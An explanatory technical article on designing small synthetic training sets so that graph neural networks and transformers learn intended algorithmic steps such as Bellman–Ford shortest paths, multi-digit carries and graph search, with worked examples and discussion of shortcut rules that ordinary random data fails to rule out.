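# Designing small training sets to isolate the algorithmic steps a neural network learns

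## Graph networks, shortest paths and the question of what was learned

A designed training set is a small set of synthetic examples, each of which rules out particular wrong ways of solving a task. The idea comes from neural algorithmic reasoning, a branch of machine learning in which researchers train neural networks to carry out classical algorithms. These algorithms work on inputs of any size, but a network may match the right answers on its training examples by a computation that fails on other inputs. A handful of well-chosen examples can leave only one or a few computations that fit them all.

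The standard example in this field is the shortest-path problem, which is to find the shortest distance from one town to every other, given a map of roads and their lengths. The algorithm is Bellman–Ford, from the 1950s, and the networks are graph neural networks. Both are simple enough to run by hand on a small case.

### Graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a weighted graph, each edge has a number, such as a length. A graph neural network keeps a value at every node and updates all the values in rounds. In each round, the network computes one message to each node from each of its neighbours, using the neighbour's value and the weight of the connecting edge. An aggregation rule combines the node's messages into one, and an update function computes the node's new value from the combined message and its old value.

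For example, a graph might have three nodes in a row, A, B and C, with starting values 4, 2 and 6. The edge between A and B has weight 1, and the edge between B and C has weight 3. Each message is half the neighbour's value plus twice the edge weight. Aggregation takes the smallest message, and the update averages it with the node's old value. All the nodes update at once. B receives 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 4 from A and 0.5 × 6 + 2 × 3 = 9 from C, so it averages 4 with its old value of 2 and moves to 3. A and C each have only B as a neighbour. A receives 3 and moves to 3.5, while C receives 7 and moves to 6.5. After one round, the values are 3.5, 3 and 6.5.

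The "half" and the "twice" in this example are parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a real network, the value at a node is usually a list of numbers, and the message and update functions are small feedforward networks with many parameters. Each round is one layer, and after K layers a node's value can depend on nodes up to K edges away. Every node uses the same functions, so the same network can run on a graph with three nodes or three thousand.

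Designers can choose among several aggregation rules, and the choice matters a good deal for shortest paths. Min aggregation takes the smallest message, which gave node B a value of 4. A sum would have given it 13, and a mean 6.5.

### The Bellman–Ford step

Bellman–Ford finds the distance from one node, the source, to all the others. It starts with 0 at the source and a large number β at every other node, where β stands for "not yet reached". It then repeats one update:

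dₖ(v) = min { dₖ₋₁(u) + w(u, v) }, taken over all neighbours u of v and v itself

Here dₖ(v) is the value at node v after k steps and w(u, v) is the weight of the edge between u and v. The weight from a node to itself is 0, so a node keeps its value unless a route through a neighbour is shorter. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*. They require β to exceed the sum of all the edge weights, so that every real route is shorter than β.

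An example graph has four nodes, s, a, b and c, where s is the source. The edges are s–a with weight 5, s–b with weight 1, a–b with weight 2 and a–c with weight 1. The weights add up to 9, so β = 100 is safe.

| Node | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 100 | 5 | 3 |
| b | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 100 | 100 | 6 |

In step 1, node a takes the smallest of 0 + 5 from s, 100 + 2 from b, 100 + 1 from c and its own 100, which is 5. Node b takes 0 + 1 = 1 from s. Node c stays at 100 because its only neighbour is a, whose value was 100 at the start of the step. In step 2, node a drops from 5 to 3 because the path through b has length 1 + 2. Node c takes 5 + 1 = 6, again using a's value from the start of the step.

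After two steps, the value at node c is 6, but its true distance from the source is 4. The shortest route, s–b–a–c, uses three edges, and two steps cover only routes of at most two. The 6 is the correct two-step distance. In general, the K-step distance is the length of the shortest route from the source that uses at most K edges, and K Bellman–Ford steps from the usual start compute it exactly. A third step would lower the value at c to 4.

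### Algorithmic alignment

One round of a graph neural network with min aggregation has this form:

hₖ(v) = U( min { M( hₖ₋₁(u), w(u, v) ) }, hₖ₋₁(v) )

where h is the value at a node, M is the message function and U is the update function. If M adds its two inputs and U passes the minimum on unchanged, this is the Bellman–Ford step. In the three-node example it would be enough to set both parameters to 1, drop the averaging and count each node as its own neighbour.

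Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, called this kind of match algorithmic alignment. A network aligns with an algorithm if its modules can each take over one of the algorithm's steps and learn it from few examples. For shortest paths, the graph network already contains the loop over nodes and neighbours, so it only has to learn the step inside the loop. A single large feedforward network would have to learn the whole loop. Xu and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the number of examples needed, and this bound falls as alignment improves. The proof covers only a simplified setting in which the modules train one after another, each with its own correct labels. In practice, the modules train together without such labels.

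Taking the minimum can also help a graph network handle numbers larger than those in its training data. Feedforward networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, quickly become straight-line functions outside their training range. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved this for very wide two-layer networks in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* and observed it in others. With min aggregation, the message function has to learn only addition, which is a straight-line function, so it can stay accurate far outside the training range. With sum aggregation, it would have to learn a curved function to imitate a minimum, and the imitation would fail on larger numbers. In their shortest-path experiments, networks with min aggregation generalized to new graphs much better than those with sum aggregation.

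Bellman–Ford is one case of dynamic programming, the method of solving a problem by combining the answers to smaller problems of the same type. Dudzik and Veličković, in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, worked out how dynamic programming in general relates to graph networks. Each smaller problem corresponds to a node, and the rule for combining answers, which is the minimum in Bellman–Ford, corresponds to the network's aggregation.

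Alignment makes the right computation available and easy to learn, but it does not guarantee that training will find it. Even when training does, the parameters need not resemble the algorithm. For example, a network whose message function doubles every sum and whose update function halves the result computes the same distances as one that does neither. Nerem and colleagues illustrate this with a network of five parameters, for which infinitely many settings implement the Bellman–Ford step exactly. Determining what a network has learned therefore requires examining the computation it performs, rather than comparing its parameters one by one with a textbook formula.

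### Loss, test sets and circuits

The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples. Training lowers the loss by changing the parameters a little at a time. By itself, a loss near zero means only that the network reproduces the training answers.

A test set contains examples that were not used in training. If they come from the same generator as the training data, good results show that the network can handle similar inputs. A test set outside the training distribution contains inputs that the generator would not produce, such as much larger graphs. Size generalization means correct behaviour on inputs larger than any in training.

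The two kinds of test can give very different results. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained several graph networks on an ordinary distribution of randomly generated graphs, with 100 graphs of 20 nodes from each of seven families and random edge weights. For every node, the network had to predict the previous node on the shortest path from the source. On new graphs of 20 nodes, a network that averaged its messages was right 93.8% of the time and one that took the largest message was right 97.1% of the time. (Taking a maximum is equivalent to taking a minimum with the signs reversed.) On graphs of 100 nodes, the averaging network fell to 44.2%, while the other still reached 90.9%. The two networks had clearly not learned the same thing, although their scores were similar at the training size.

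Researchers can also look inside the network. They draw it as a diagram with a point for each neuron and an arrow wherever one neuron's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subset of these connections claimed to carry out a given computation. The claim gains support if the subset can perform the computation alone and the network fails without it. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on two Bellman–Ford steps, and a circuit of 10 of its 18,240 connections passed both checks.

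### One set of answers, several computations

If every edge in the four-node graph had weight 1 instead, the distances after two steps would be 0 at s, 1 at a, 1 at b and 2 at c. A rule that counts edges would give the same distances as the rule that adds edge weights. The counting rule adds 1 for each edge crossed, whatever its weight, and 0 for staying at a node. A network could learn either rule from this graph and reach a loss of zero.

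With the original weights, the rules give different distances. Counting edges gives 1, 1 and 2 for a, b and c, while the correct two-step distances are 3, 1 and 6. The count is correct for b only because its edge to the source has weight 1.

More graphs with all weights equal to 1, or larger ones, would not help. Suppose that the message has the form d(u) + g(w), where g is the function of the weight that the network has learned. Every such graph fixes g at the same two points, g(0) = 0, from each node's link to itself, and g(1) = 1. The correct function, g(w) = w, passes through both points, but so do g(w) = w² and the function that equals 1 for every positive weight, which amounts to counting edges. A test of size generalization on large graphs with weights of 1 would therefore give a perfect score to a network that ignores the weights.

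Edge counting is a rival computation here, meaning that it differs from the intended one but gives the same answers on some or all of the training data. A single edge of weight 5 from the source separates all three functions, since they give 5, 25 and 1. This example does not exclude every rival, because infinitely many curves pass through three points, just as they do through two. Examples alone can never exclude them all, so something else has to limit which functions the network can represent or penalize the unusual ones.

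In practice, networks sometimes learn a rival to the expected algorithm, called a shortcut. A study by He and colleagues trained a network to compute each node's distance from a source and to decide whether the node can be reached from it. The textbook method for reachability, breadth-first search, spreads a yes-or-no mark outward from the source and needs no distances. The network scored 100% on reachability in tests on graphs of up to 200 nodes, although no training graph had more than six. Its circuit showed that it decided reachability by checking whether the distance it had already computed was small enough, without running a separate search. The training graphs came from a set-up that Nerem and colleagues had designed to pin down the distance computation, and they weren't chosen to separate the two ways of deciding reachability.

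### Choosing the examples

That set-up is the main worked case of a designed training set. Nerem and colleagues trained min-aggregation networks on a few small graphs, mostly paths, whose nodes lie in a single line, with specified weights and starting values. They added a sparsity penalty to the loss, which penalizes nonzero parameters and so discourages needlessly complicated functions. They proved that a network that reaches the minimum of this combined loss carries out K steps of Bellman–Ford on graphs of any size. Training rarely reaches the exact minimum. For networks that come close, the published version (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee in terms of outputs. If the loss is within ε of the minimum, the K-step distances are correct up to an error proportional to ε.

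Others have since widened the approach. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a finite set of small instances is enough for a broad class of algorithms, including those for minimum spanning trees and the knapsack problem. It also proves that standard graph networks cannot learn certain other algorithms. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) replaces example graphs with binary instructions for the functions that run at each node.

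For any algorithm, the first step is to identify which other computations would produce the same answers and why ordinary data fails to distinguish them from the intended algorithm. Without this, there is no basis for choosing examples. The next step is to choose the graphs, weights and starting states, along with an architecture and a penalty under which a low loss rules out those other computations. The trained network then needs checking, because a proof about the minimum of a loss does not show that a particular training run came close to it. This check has to come before any judgment about how far the result extends to other algorithms and to networks whose training data nobody designed.

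## Why ordinary training data can hide a learned step

The first decision is whether a designed training set is needed. Most researchers use an ordinary training distribution, meaning examples drawn at random from a broad generator, such as pairs of random numbers to add or random graphs with random weights. Although this data looks varied and a computer can generate any amount of it, the step of interest may affect the answer in only a tiny share of the examples. A network without the step then has almost the same loss as a network with it. A short calculation can often show whether this is the case.

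### Long carries and long routes

In decimal addition, two random digits form one of 100 equally likely pairs. Ten of these pairs sum to 9, so a sum of 9 has probability 0.1. Forty-five pairs sum to 10 or more, so a pair produces a carry by itself with probability 0.45. A pair that sums to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one from the right.

In 55555 + 44446 = 100001, the last digits sum to 11, and the carry passes through four pairs of digits that each sum to 9. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the last digits of the two numbers being added. A carry travels this far with probability 0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000045, or in about one of every 22,000 random five-digit sums. A training run on 1.8 million random sums would include about 81 such cases. A test set of 10,000 random sums would have a 64% chance of containing none, so a network that failed on all such cases could still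 get a perfect score.

For shortest paths, the equivalent of a long carry is a route with many edges. Suppose a random graph has 200 nodes, the largest size that He and colleagues tested, and each pair of nodes has an edge with probability 0.5. Two given nodes are more than two edges apart only if no edge joins them and none of the other 198 nodes is a neighbour of both. Each of those 198 nodes is a neighbour of both with probability 0.25, so the probability that the two given nodes are more than two edges apart is 0.5 × 0.75¹⁹⁸, or about 9 × 10⁻²⁶. The graph has 19,900 pairs of nodes, and the chance that any pair is more than two edges apart is still below 2 × 10⁻²¹.

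Two Bellman–Ford steps reach every node of a graph like this. Later steps can still lower some distances, but they never give a node its first one.

Sparser random graphs have only slightly longer routes. If the average number of neighbours stays fixed above 1, the diameter (the largest number of edges separating any two connected nodes) grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections* (2019) uses this known result in a proof about chains of inference. With 200 nodes and an average of four neighbours each, a typical route has about log₄ 200 = 3.8 edges. *Landmark-Based Node Representations for Shortest Path Distance Approximations in Random Graphs* (2025) reports an experiment in which four kinds of graph network learned distances from random graphs with an average of four or five neighbours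 per node. Their predictions levelled off at the longer distances, even when the networks had more layers than a typical route has edges. The paper attributes this to the networks, but a shortage of long routes in the training data could also have contributed, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

A larger random graph is also a weak test of whether a network can follow long routes. In *SALSA-CLRS*, Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023) trained three graph networks to perform breadth-first search, using random graphs of at most 16 nodes. On random graphs of 1,600 nodes, the networks were still right for 98% to 99% of the nodes. On Delaunay graphs of the same size, which join neighbouring points in a plane and so have much longer routes, they were right for only 40% to 56%.

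### How a rare case affects the loss

The training loss is an average over examples, so each type of example counts in proportion to its frequency:

average loss = Σ (frequency of the type) × (loss on that type)

Suppose a network cannot handle the full-length carry and gives the correct digit a probability of only 1 in 10,000 when one occurs. With the usual logarithmic loss, each such example has a loss of 9.2. These examples occur with a frequency of 0.000045, so they add about 0.0004 to the average loss. A network that could not add single digits at all, and guessed evenly among the ten, would have a loss of 2.3 on nearly every example, which adds over 5,000 times as much to the average.

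Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss, so it tends to fix the common failure first. The rare failure seldom affects an update, because with 64 examples per batch, a full-length carry appears only about once in 350 batches.

A penalty on parameters can make the omission permanent. If the parameters for the rare step would add 0.001 to the penalty but reduce the loss from errors by only 0.0004, the network with the lowest total loss omits the step. Further training on the same distribution would therefore not help.

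### Addition with more carries

Experiments on transformers that add numbers show the same pattern. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence of tokens, such as the digits and signs of a sum. Its attention heads move information between positions in the sequence, and small feedforward networks then process it at each position. These transformers write the answer from left to right, so they must work out the leading digit first, even though it may depend on a carry from the far right.

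In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums. They divided addition into smaller tasks, including adding a pair of digits while ignoring carries, using a carry from the pair to the right, and passing a carry through a 9. By their account, learning to add digit pairs lowers the loss by about 50%, while learning to pass a carry through a 9 lowers it by about 5%. The network could add digit pairs accurately before it could use carries accurately. It handled 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through one 9, but had a high loss on sums such as 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry passes through two.

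The mechanism they found explains the failure. For a digit in the middle of the answer, three attention heads each collect information about one digit pair:

- the pair in the same column, for its sum;
- the next pair to the right, for whether it produces a carry, sums to 9 or does neither;
- the pair after that, for whether it produces a carry.

A feedforward network combines the three results. The calculation uses nothing from further right, so it loses a carry that has to pass through two 9s.

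This rule is rarely wrong. For the thousands digit, it fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.0045. If the network used it for every digit, the two digits further left would fail about as often, and 1.35% of random five-digit sums would be wrong. In later tests, a one-layer network of this kind failed on 12,621 of a million questions, or 1.26%. The comparison is rough, since the original network calculated the first two answer digits somewhat differently. Still, it shows how a network can be almost 99% accurate with a rule that uses no digits more than two columns to the right.

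Those later tests come from *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), which they have since revised and extended. They changed the generator so that 60% of the training examples favoured known hard cases and the other 40% stayed random. To produce long carries, they changed randomly chosen digits in one number so that each summed to 9 with the matching digit in the other. They treated subtraction in the same way. An early network had answered −000000 when the two numbers were identical. Only 0.0001% of random six-digit questions have identical numbers, so they raised the frequency to 0.6%.

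In a one-layer network, the extra carries made training faster but did not lower the final loss. Adding attention heads to that layer did not help either. The smallest network that did much better had two layers with three heads each, and it made no errors in a million five-digit addition questions. Of the 46 networks in the study, 29 made fewer than ten errors per million questions.

The accurate networks use a method without the three-column limit. They classify each digit pair as producing a carry, producing none, or uncertain if it sums to 9. An uncertain pair takes the classification of the pair to its right. In 555 + 448, the first two pairs are uncertain and the last produces a carry, so both uncertain pairs resolve to a carry and the answer begins with 1. Quirke and colleagues found the parts of this method in all 27 accurate networks that perform addition. In four of the networks,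 they also altered internal values and confirmed that the resolved carry determined the answer digits. They do not claim that the method extends to large language models.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) had earlier reported a similar result for sums longer than those in training. It compared easy sums with hard ones, whose chains of carries were longer than any in the training data. Networks that wrote the answer starting from its leading digit could handle longer numbers in the easy sums but not in the hard ones. After the researchers balanced the training data to include many long chains, these networks succeeded on the hard sums too.

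### Graph search at controlled depths

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) directly compares ordinary and balanced data for graph search. Each example is a directed graph without cycles, with a start node and a goal node. The transformer must name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. The paper measures difficulty by the lookahead, the number of steps a search needs to tell the right first move from the wrong ones. If the goal is five edges away but every other branch ends after two, the lookahead is 2, because the search has ruled out the other branches by then.

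The ordinary generator places the nodes in order and gives each one between one and four random parents among the earlier nodes. In 10 million such graphs of 41 nodes, the lookahead was usually 1 or 2, and values above 6 were possible but "astronomically unlikely". The balanced generator picks a lookahead up to 20, with each value equally likely, and builds a graph to match. A third generator produces stars, in which several chains of equal length run outward from the start node.

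The researchers trained one six-layer transformer on each type of data, with 883 million examples each. The network trained on ordinary graphs had low accuracy on deeper searches, even at a lookahead of 5, which its training data included. The network trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on ordinary ones. The network trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three types. Since all three networks were trained on the same number of examples, the difference came from what the examples contained.

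Graphs balanced for depth can still contain regularities that a network could use instead of searching. The generator begins with a chain of the chosen length from the start to the goal, then adds other chains of about the same length from the start. At this stage, the start is the only node with no incoming edge, and every other node has exactly one. To remove these regularities, Saparov and colleagues added a chain that leads into the start node, and further nodes with varying numbers of parents and children. They also shuffled the node labels.

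They then examined what the successful network computed on 2,000 graphs that were not in the training data. For nearly all of them, they could trace a method they call path merging. For each node, the network stores a set of other nodes that can be reached from it. Each layer merges these sets, so if node 3 can be reached from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the network records that node 5 can be reached from node 1. The distance covered can double with every layer.

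The balanced data still did not fully determine what the network learned. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 succeeded at 13 and 14 but not beyond. Saparov and colleagues found that its layers often merged smaller sets than they could have, and the training data had never required larger ones. As the researchers allowed larger graphs, the share of training runs that learned the task at all fell towards zero, and using larger networks did not solve the problem.

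Two papers prove that transformers learn to search, but their proofs also rely on carefully chosen data. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows that a two-layer transformer learns depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. The proof requires a first layer fixed in advance and training data that treats all node labels alike, and the paper leaves broader distributions of graphs to future work. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes in its main analysis that goals are evenly balanced across the search tree, and covers unbalanced goals in a separate section.

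### Features that vary together

A step can also stay hidden in data where it always matters, if a simpler feature nearly always gives the same answer. The step and the feature are then confounded, meaning the data cannot show which one the network uses. The graphs in Section 1 with all weights equal to 1 are an extreme case. Here too, more examples from the same generator do not help.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a confounded feature in ordinary random graphs. They trained two-layer transformers to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether any path connects them. The graphs had 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08. A graph counted as correct only if the network was right about every pair. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs from the same generator, but they scored close to zero on graphs made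 of either two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate cliques, groups in which every node has an edge to every other.

The networks relied partly on each node's degree, or number of edges. In these random graphs, about one node in five has no edges (0.92¹⁹ ≈ 0.21) and so is connected to no others, while nodes with many edges usually belong to the same large component. Predicting that two nodes are connected whenever both have high degrees therefore works well. In the pair of cliques, every node has nine edges, so this method labels all 190 pairs as connected and is wrong about the 100 pairs that lie in different cliques.

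The networks had enough layers for the correct method. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell whether two nodes are connected when they are up to 3ᴸ edges apart. For two layers, the limit is nine edges, exactly the length of a ten-node chain. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit in their experiments.

They explain the failure by following how training changes the weights of the simplified network. These weights divide into two parts. One passes information only along edges and so implements the correct method. The other adds up information over the whole graph and amounts to the degree rule. Both parts grow early in training, and after that the outcome depends on the data:

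- Disconnected graphs weaken the degree rule, because it predicts paths that do not exist.
- Connected nodes more than 3ᴸ edges apart strengthen it, because the correct method cannot reach that far in L layers and the degree rule still gives the right answer.

The remedy was to remove the graphs with a diameter above the limit. In a one-layer network, the part that follows edges then accounted for nearly all the weights. A standard two-layer transformer trained on graphs with diameters of at most nine learned to handle the two chains.

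Removing too many graphs from the training data caused a different failure. A one-layer network has a limit of three edges. When Ye and colleagues trained it only on graphs with diameters of at most two, it solved the shorter of two kinds of test chain but not the longer. A maximum diameter of three gave the best results overall. When the maximum was four, the network struggled to learn the correct method, though including a small proportion of graphs beyond the three-edge limit did no harm.

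In the earlier search experiments, Saparov and colleagues improved their data by adding deep cases, but deep cases help only if the network has enough layers to solve them. Otherwise they can reward a shortcut. The one-layer addition network partly fits this explanation. Adding more examples with long carries did not lower its loss, though nobody has shown that they strengthened a shortcut. A network needs data that reaches the limit of what its layers can solve and seldom exceeds it.

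In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers were almost perfect on grids, but their test loss kept rising on graphs made of disconnected chains. The paper suggests that grids are easier because the network can assign each node a position in a low-dimensional space and infer connectivity from the positions. If that is right, high accuracy on grids is weak evidence that a network follows edges.

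These studies also show that a network can learn both the correct method and a shortcut. In the connectivity experiments on unfiltered graphs, the trained weights contained both the edge-following part and the degree rule. Some of Quirke and colleagues' networks that both add and subtract have an accurate method for borrowing, but also roughly predict the sign of the answer from the first digit alone, since a number that starts with 8 or 9 is more likely to give a positive result. Several partial rules can each cover some of the examples, and the loss measures only their combined result. Finding the intended step inside a network therefore does not show that the step produces every correct answer.

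### When broad data is enough

A reasonable argument for using ordinary training data is that a broad generator produces far more examples than a network can memorize. Five-digit addition has 10 billion possible questions, while the networks that Quirke and colleagues trained have about 10 million parameters. To answer new questions well, a network has to compute something general, and as the questions become more varied, fewer partial rules fit them all.

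Some experiments support this. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes a two-layer transformer that reached perfect accuracy on four-digit addition, using a data set of about 50 million examples. Analysis of its internal values showed that it carried digits correctly. The connectivity experiments also support broad data to some extent. Ye and colleagues kept the random generator and discarded the graphs that were too wide for the network, without drawing any by hand.

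In four-digit addition, however, carries cannot run very far. A carry from the lowest pair that passes through two 9s has probability 0.45 × 0.1² = 0.0045, 100 times that of the five-digit cascade. Fifty million examples would include more than 200,000 of them. The successful network had therefore seen the difficult step many times without any change to the generator, so its success does not contradict the failures on longer carries.

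The effect of varied training data also depends on the architecture. The averaging network of Veličković and colleagues was trained on broad data but still learned a computation that failed on larger graphs, and it did even worse on reachability than on shortest paths. Its reachability accuracy, averaged over the steps of the search, fell from 100% at 20 nodes to 27.2% at 100 nodes, while the network that took the maximum was still 99.9% accurate at 100 nodes.

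The strongest argument for broad data is that it may happen to expose wrong computations the designer did not anticipate. A hand-designed set separates the intended step only from the wrong computations on the designer's list. The reachability shortcut that He and colleagues found, for example, came from a small set designed for shortest distances. This is a good reason to include varied graphs in the tests, whatever the training data, but a weaker reason to train only on random data. The chance of exposing a wrong computation depends on how often the generator produces a case that distinguishes it from the intended step. That chance is small for the full-length carry and practically zero for long routes in dense random graphs.

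### Reweighting the generator or building a new set

In practice, the decision starts with a list of rival rules and, for each, a case where its result differs from that of the intended step. For two steps of Bellman–Ford, one possible rival never replaces the first distance a node receives. In the four-node graph of Section 1, this rule would leave node a at 5, but the correct two-step distance is 3. The two rules give different results on a triangle where the two-edge route from the source is shorter than the direct edge.

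How often the generator produces such a case depends on the edge weights and the shape of the graphs. In Veličković and colleagues' data, edge weights are uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 1, so a given two-edge route is shorter than a given direct edge with probability 0.07. If they were uniform between 0 and 1, the probability would be 0.17. Three of the seven graph families in their generator are ladders, grids and trees, which contain no triangles, so in those graphs the source never has both a direct edge and a two-edge route to the same node.

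Where the probability is hard to calculate, a researcher can write both rules as short programs, run them on a sample from the generator and count the disagreements. This works well when the frequency of disagreement is 0.07, but at 0.000045 it takes about 220,000 examples to find ten disagreements. For cases as rare as the long routes in dense graphs, no practical sample is large enough, so the frequency has to be calculated. The researcher should also count disagreements in the test set, because a test set without any cannot show whether the network learned the rival rule.

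If the separating cases are rare but easy to produce, reweighting the generator is usually the simpler choice. The researcher keeps the broad data and increases the share of those cases, as Quirke and colleagues did with carries and Saparov and colleagues did with lookahead. The random remainder helps keep the network accurate on common cases and may expose unexpected rivals. The increase can be as large as the 6,000-fold change for identical numbers, from 0.0001% to 0.6%. Before reweighting, the researcher should check that the network has enough layers to solve the added cases.

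However, reweighting cannot raise the frequency of a case that the generator never produces, or separate two features that agree in every example. It also still needs a lot of data, and a good result supports the intended step without proving it. When the separating cases are missing, or when the aim is to prove that low loss implies the correct step, it makes more sense to build a small new set, such as the path instances that Nerem and colleagues used. Their guarantee allows other training examples alongside the designed ones, but it weakens as more are added because they dilute the signal.

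Either choice can introduce new regularities. In Saparov and colleagues' first construction, searching for the node with no incoming edge would always have found the start node. Researchers therefore need to test the rival procedures again on the finished data, along with any new ones the construction has made possible.

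## Building the training graphs: structure, weights and starting states

To design a path instance, a researcher chooses the number of edges, their weights and the starting values at the nodes. Setting some of these to zero removes terms from the network's calculation, so its output depends on only one or two unknown quantities. A few such paths can then determine the unknowns one at a time. The method is easiest to follow for a single Bellman–Ford step and a network small enough to write out in full.

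### Eight paths for one step

Nerem and colleagues start with the five-parameter network mentioned in Section 1, which has a single layer. If p, q, r, b and c stand for the parameters, the network computes:

message from u to v = ReLU( p × d(u) + q × w(u, v) + b )

new value at v = ReLU( r × smallest message + c )

Here d(u) is the neighbour's value and w(u, v) is the weight of the connecting edge. Each node also sends a message to itself, over a link of weight 0. As long as r is positive and neither ReLU turns a negative number into zero, the new value is the smallest of these sums:

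rp × d(u) + rq × w(u, v) + (rb + c)

The Bellman–Ford step takes the smallest d(u) + w(u, v). The two match when rp = 1, rq = 1 and the offset, rb + c, is 0. The doubling-and-halving network of Section 1 satisfies these conditions with p = q = 2, r = 0.5 and no constants. Nerem and colleagues write in their preprint that p = q = r is enough when b and c are 0, but this is a slip, because if all three were 2, the network would multiply every distance by 4.

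The training set consists of eight paths:

| Paths | Edge weights | Starting values | Correct values after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with one edge | a = 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 0, β | 0, a |
| Four with two edges | a = 10, 12, 14 or 16, then 0 | 0, a, β | 0, a, a |

The one-edge paths start at step zero, before the algorithm has run. The source has the value 0, so the term with p drops out of its message, and the new value at the other node is rq × a + (rb + c), where a is the edge weight. This must equal 2 when the weight is 2 and 4 when the weight is 4. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 2rq = 2, so rq = 1 and the offset rb + c is 0.

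The two-edge paths start after the algorithm has run for one step, so the middle node has the value a, while the last node still has β. The edge between them has weight 0, which removes the term with q. The last node's new value, rp × a + (rb + c), must equal a. Since the offset rb + c is 0, rp = 1.

A two-edge path that started at step zero could not provide this information, because its last node would still be unreached after one step. A one-layer network's input includes a non-zero distance next to an unreached node only if the algorithm has already made some progress. The zero weight is less essential, because rq is already known and its term could be subtracted, though any error in rq would then affect the estimate of rp.

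### Why the weights vary

With a single one-edge path, the network could trade the coefficient against the offset. For a weight of 2, rq = 0.5 with an offset of 1 gives the right answer. Two different weights would settle the matter if the formula always held, but it holds only when the neighbour's message is the smallest and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Nerem and colleagues use four weights to allow for two exceptions on the one-edge paths:

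- The end node's own message may be the smallest. This message depends on β and not on a, so the output is the same number for every path where this happens. It can be right for only one of them.
- The ReLU may turn the source's message into 0. The output is then again the same number each time, and it can be right for only one path.

If the network is right on all four paths, at least two of them must follow the formula, and two are enough to determine a straight line.

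The two-edge paths need fewer weights. The last node compares p × a + b from its neighbour with p × β + b from itself. Since β is larger than every a, the sign of p alone determines which is smaller for all four paths. If the node's own message were always smaller, the output would not change with a, so two different values of a would be enough to reveal the fault. The preprint describes the experiment with this small network as using only two two-edge paths alongside the four one-edge paths. Gradient descent still brought the parameters close to the three conditions, and the relative error on test graphs of up to 200 nodes fell to 0.0018.

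The size of the weights matters when the network is only approximately right. If every output is within δ of the correct value, two weights that differ by at least 2 determine the slope of the line to within 2δ/2 = δ. The offset is the height of the line at a weight of 0, so an error in the slope affects it more when the measured weights are far from 0. The offset could be wrong by up to δ + 8δ = 9δ with weights of at most 8, and by up to 17δ with weights of up to 16. This is a reason to use the smaller weights on the one-edge paths, which determine the offset.

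Nerem and colleagues use a looser limit of 20δ in their Theorem 2.2. Take any ε between 0 and 1, and suppose that the network's value at every node of the eight graphs is within ε/20 of the correct one. Then on any graph whose edge weights are non-negative and add up to less than β, the network's value h at a node satisfies

(1 − ε)x − ε ≤ h ≤ (1 + ε)x + ε

where x is the correct value after one Bellman–Ford step. For example, if the training errors are all below 0.005, then ε = 0.1. Where the correct distance is 50, the network's answer must lie between 44.9 and 55.1. The graph can have any number of nodes.

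### Testing rival rules on the paths

Before training, a researcher can apply each rival rule to the paths by hand. The last three columns of the table below give the new value at the final node of the path.

| Rule | Source | One edge, weight 2 | One edge, weight 4 | Two edges, weights 10 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman–Ford step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Copy the smallest value nearby | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
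| Use only the edge weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count edges of positive weight | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Add 1 to the correct value | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Halve the correct value and add 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Raise any value below 1 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Copying and counting both give the right value at the end of every two-edge path, because the last edge has weight 0. They fail on the one-edge paths and at the middle node of a two-edge path. The middle node should keep its value of 10, but copying replaces it with the source's 0 and counting replaces it with 1. This is a reason to include every node in the loss, even those whose values should not change.

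The counting rule here differs slightly from the one in Section 1, which added 1 for every edge. A network that receives only a value and a weight cannot distinguish an edge of weight 0 from a node's link to itself, so it has to treat both the same way.

The rule that uses only weights gives 0 everywhere because those self-links have weight 0, which makes the smallest weight at every node 0. Without self-links, this rule would be right at the end of every one-edge path, but it would give the source the weight of the edge instead of 0. Self-links also make the task easier to learn. He and colleagues trained one network without them and found that its update function had to learn to compare a node's old value with the best new one.

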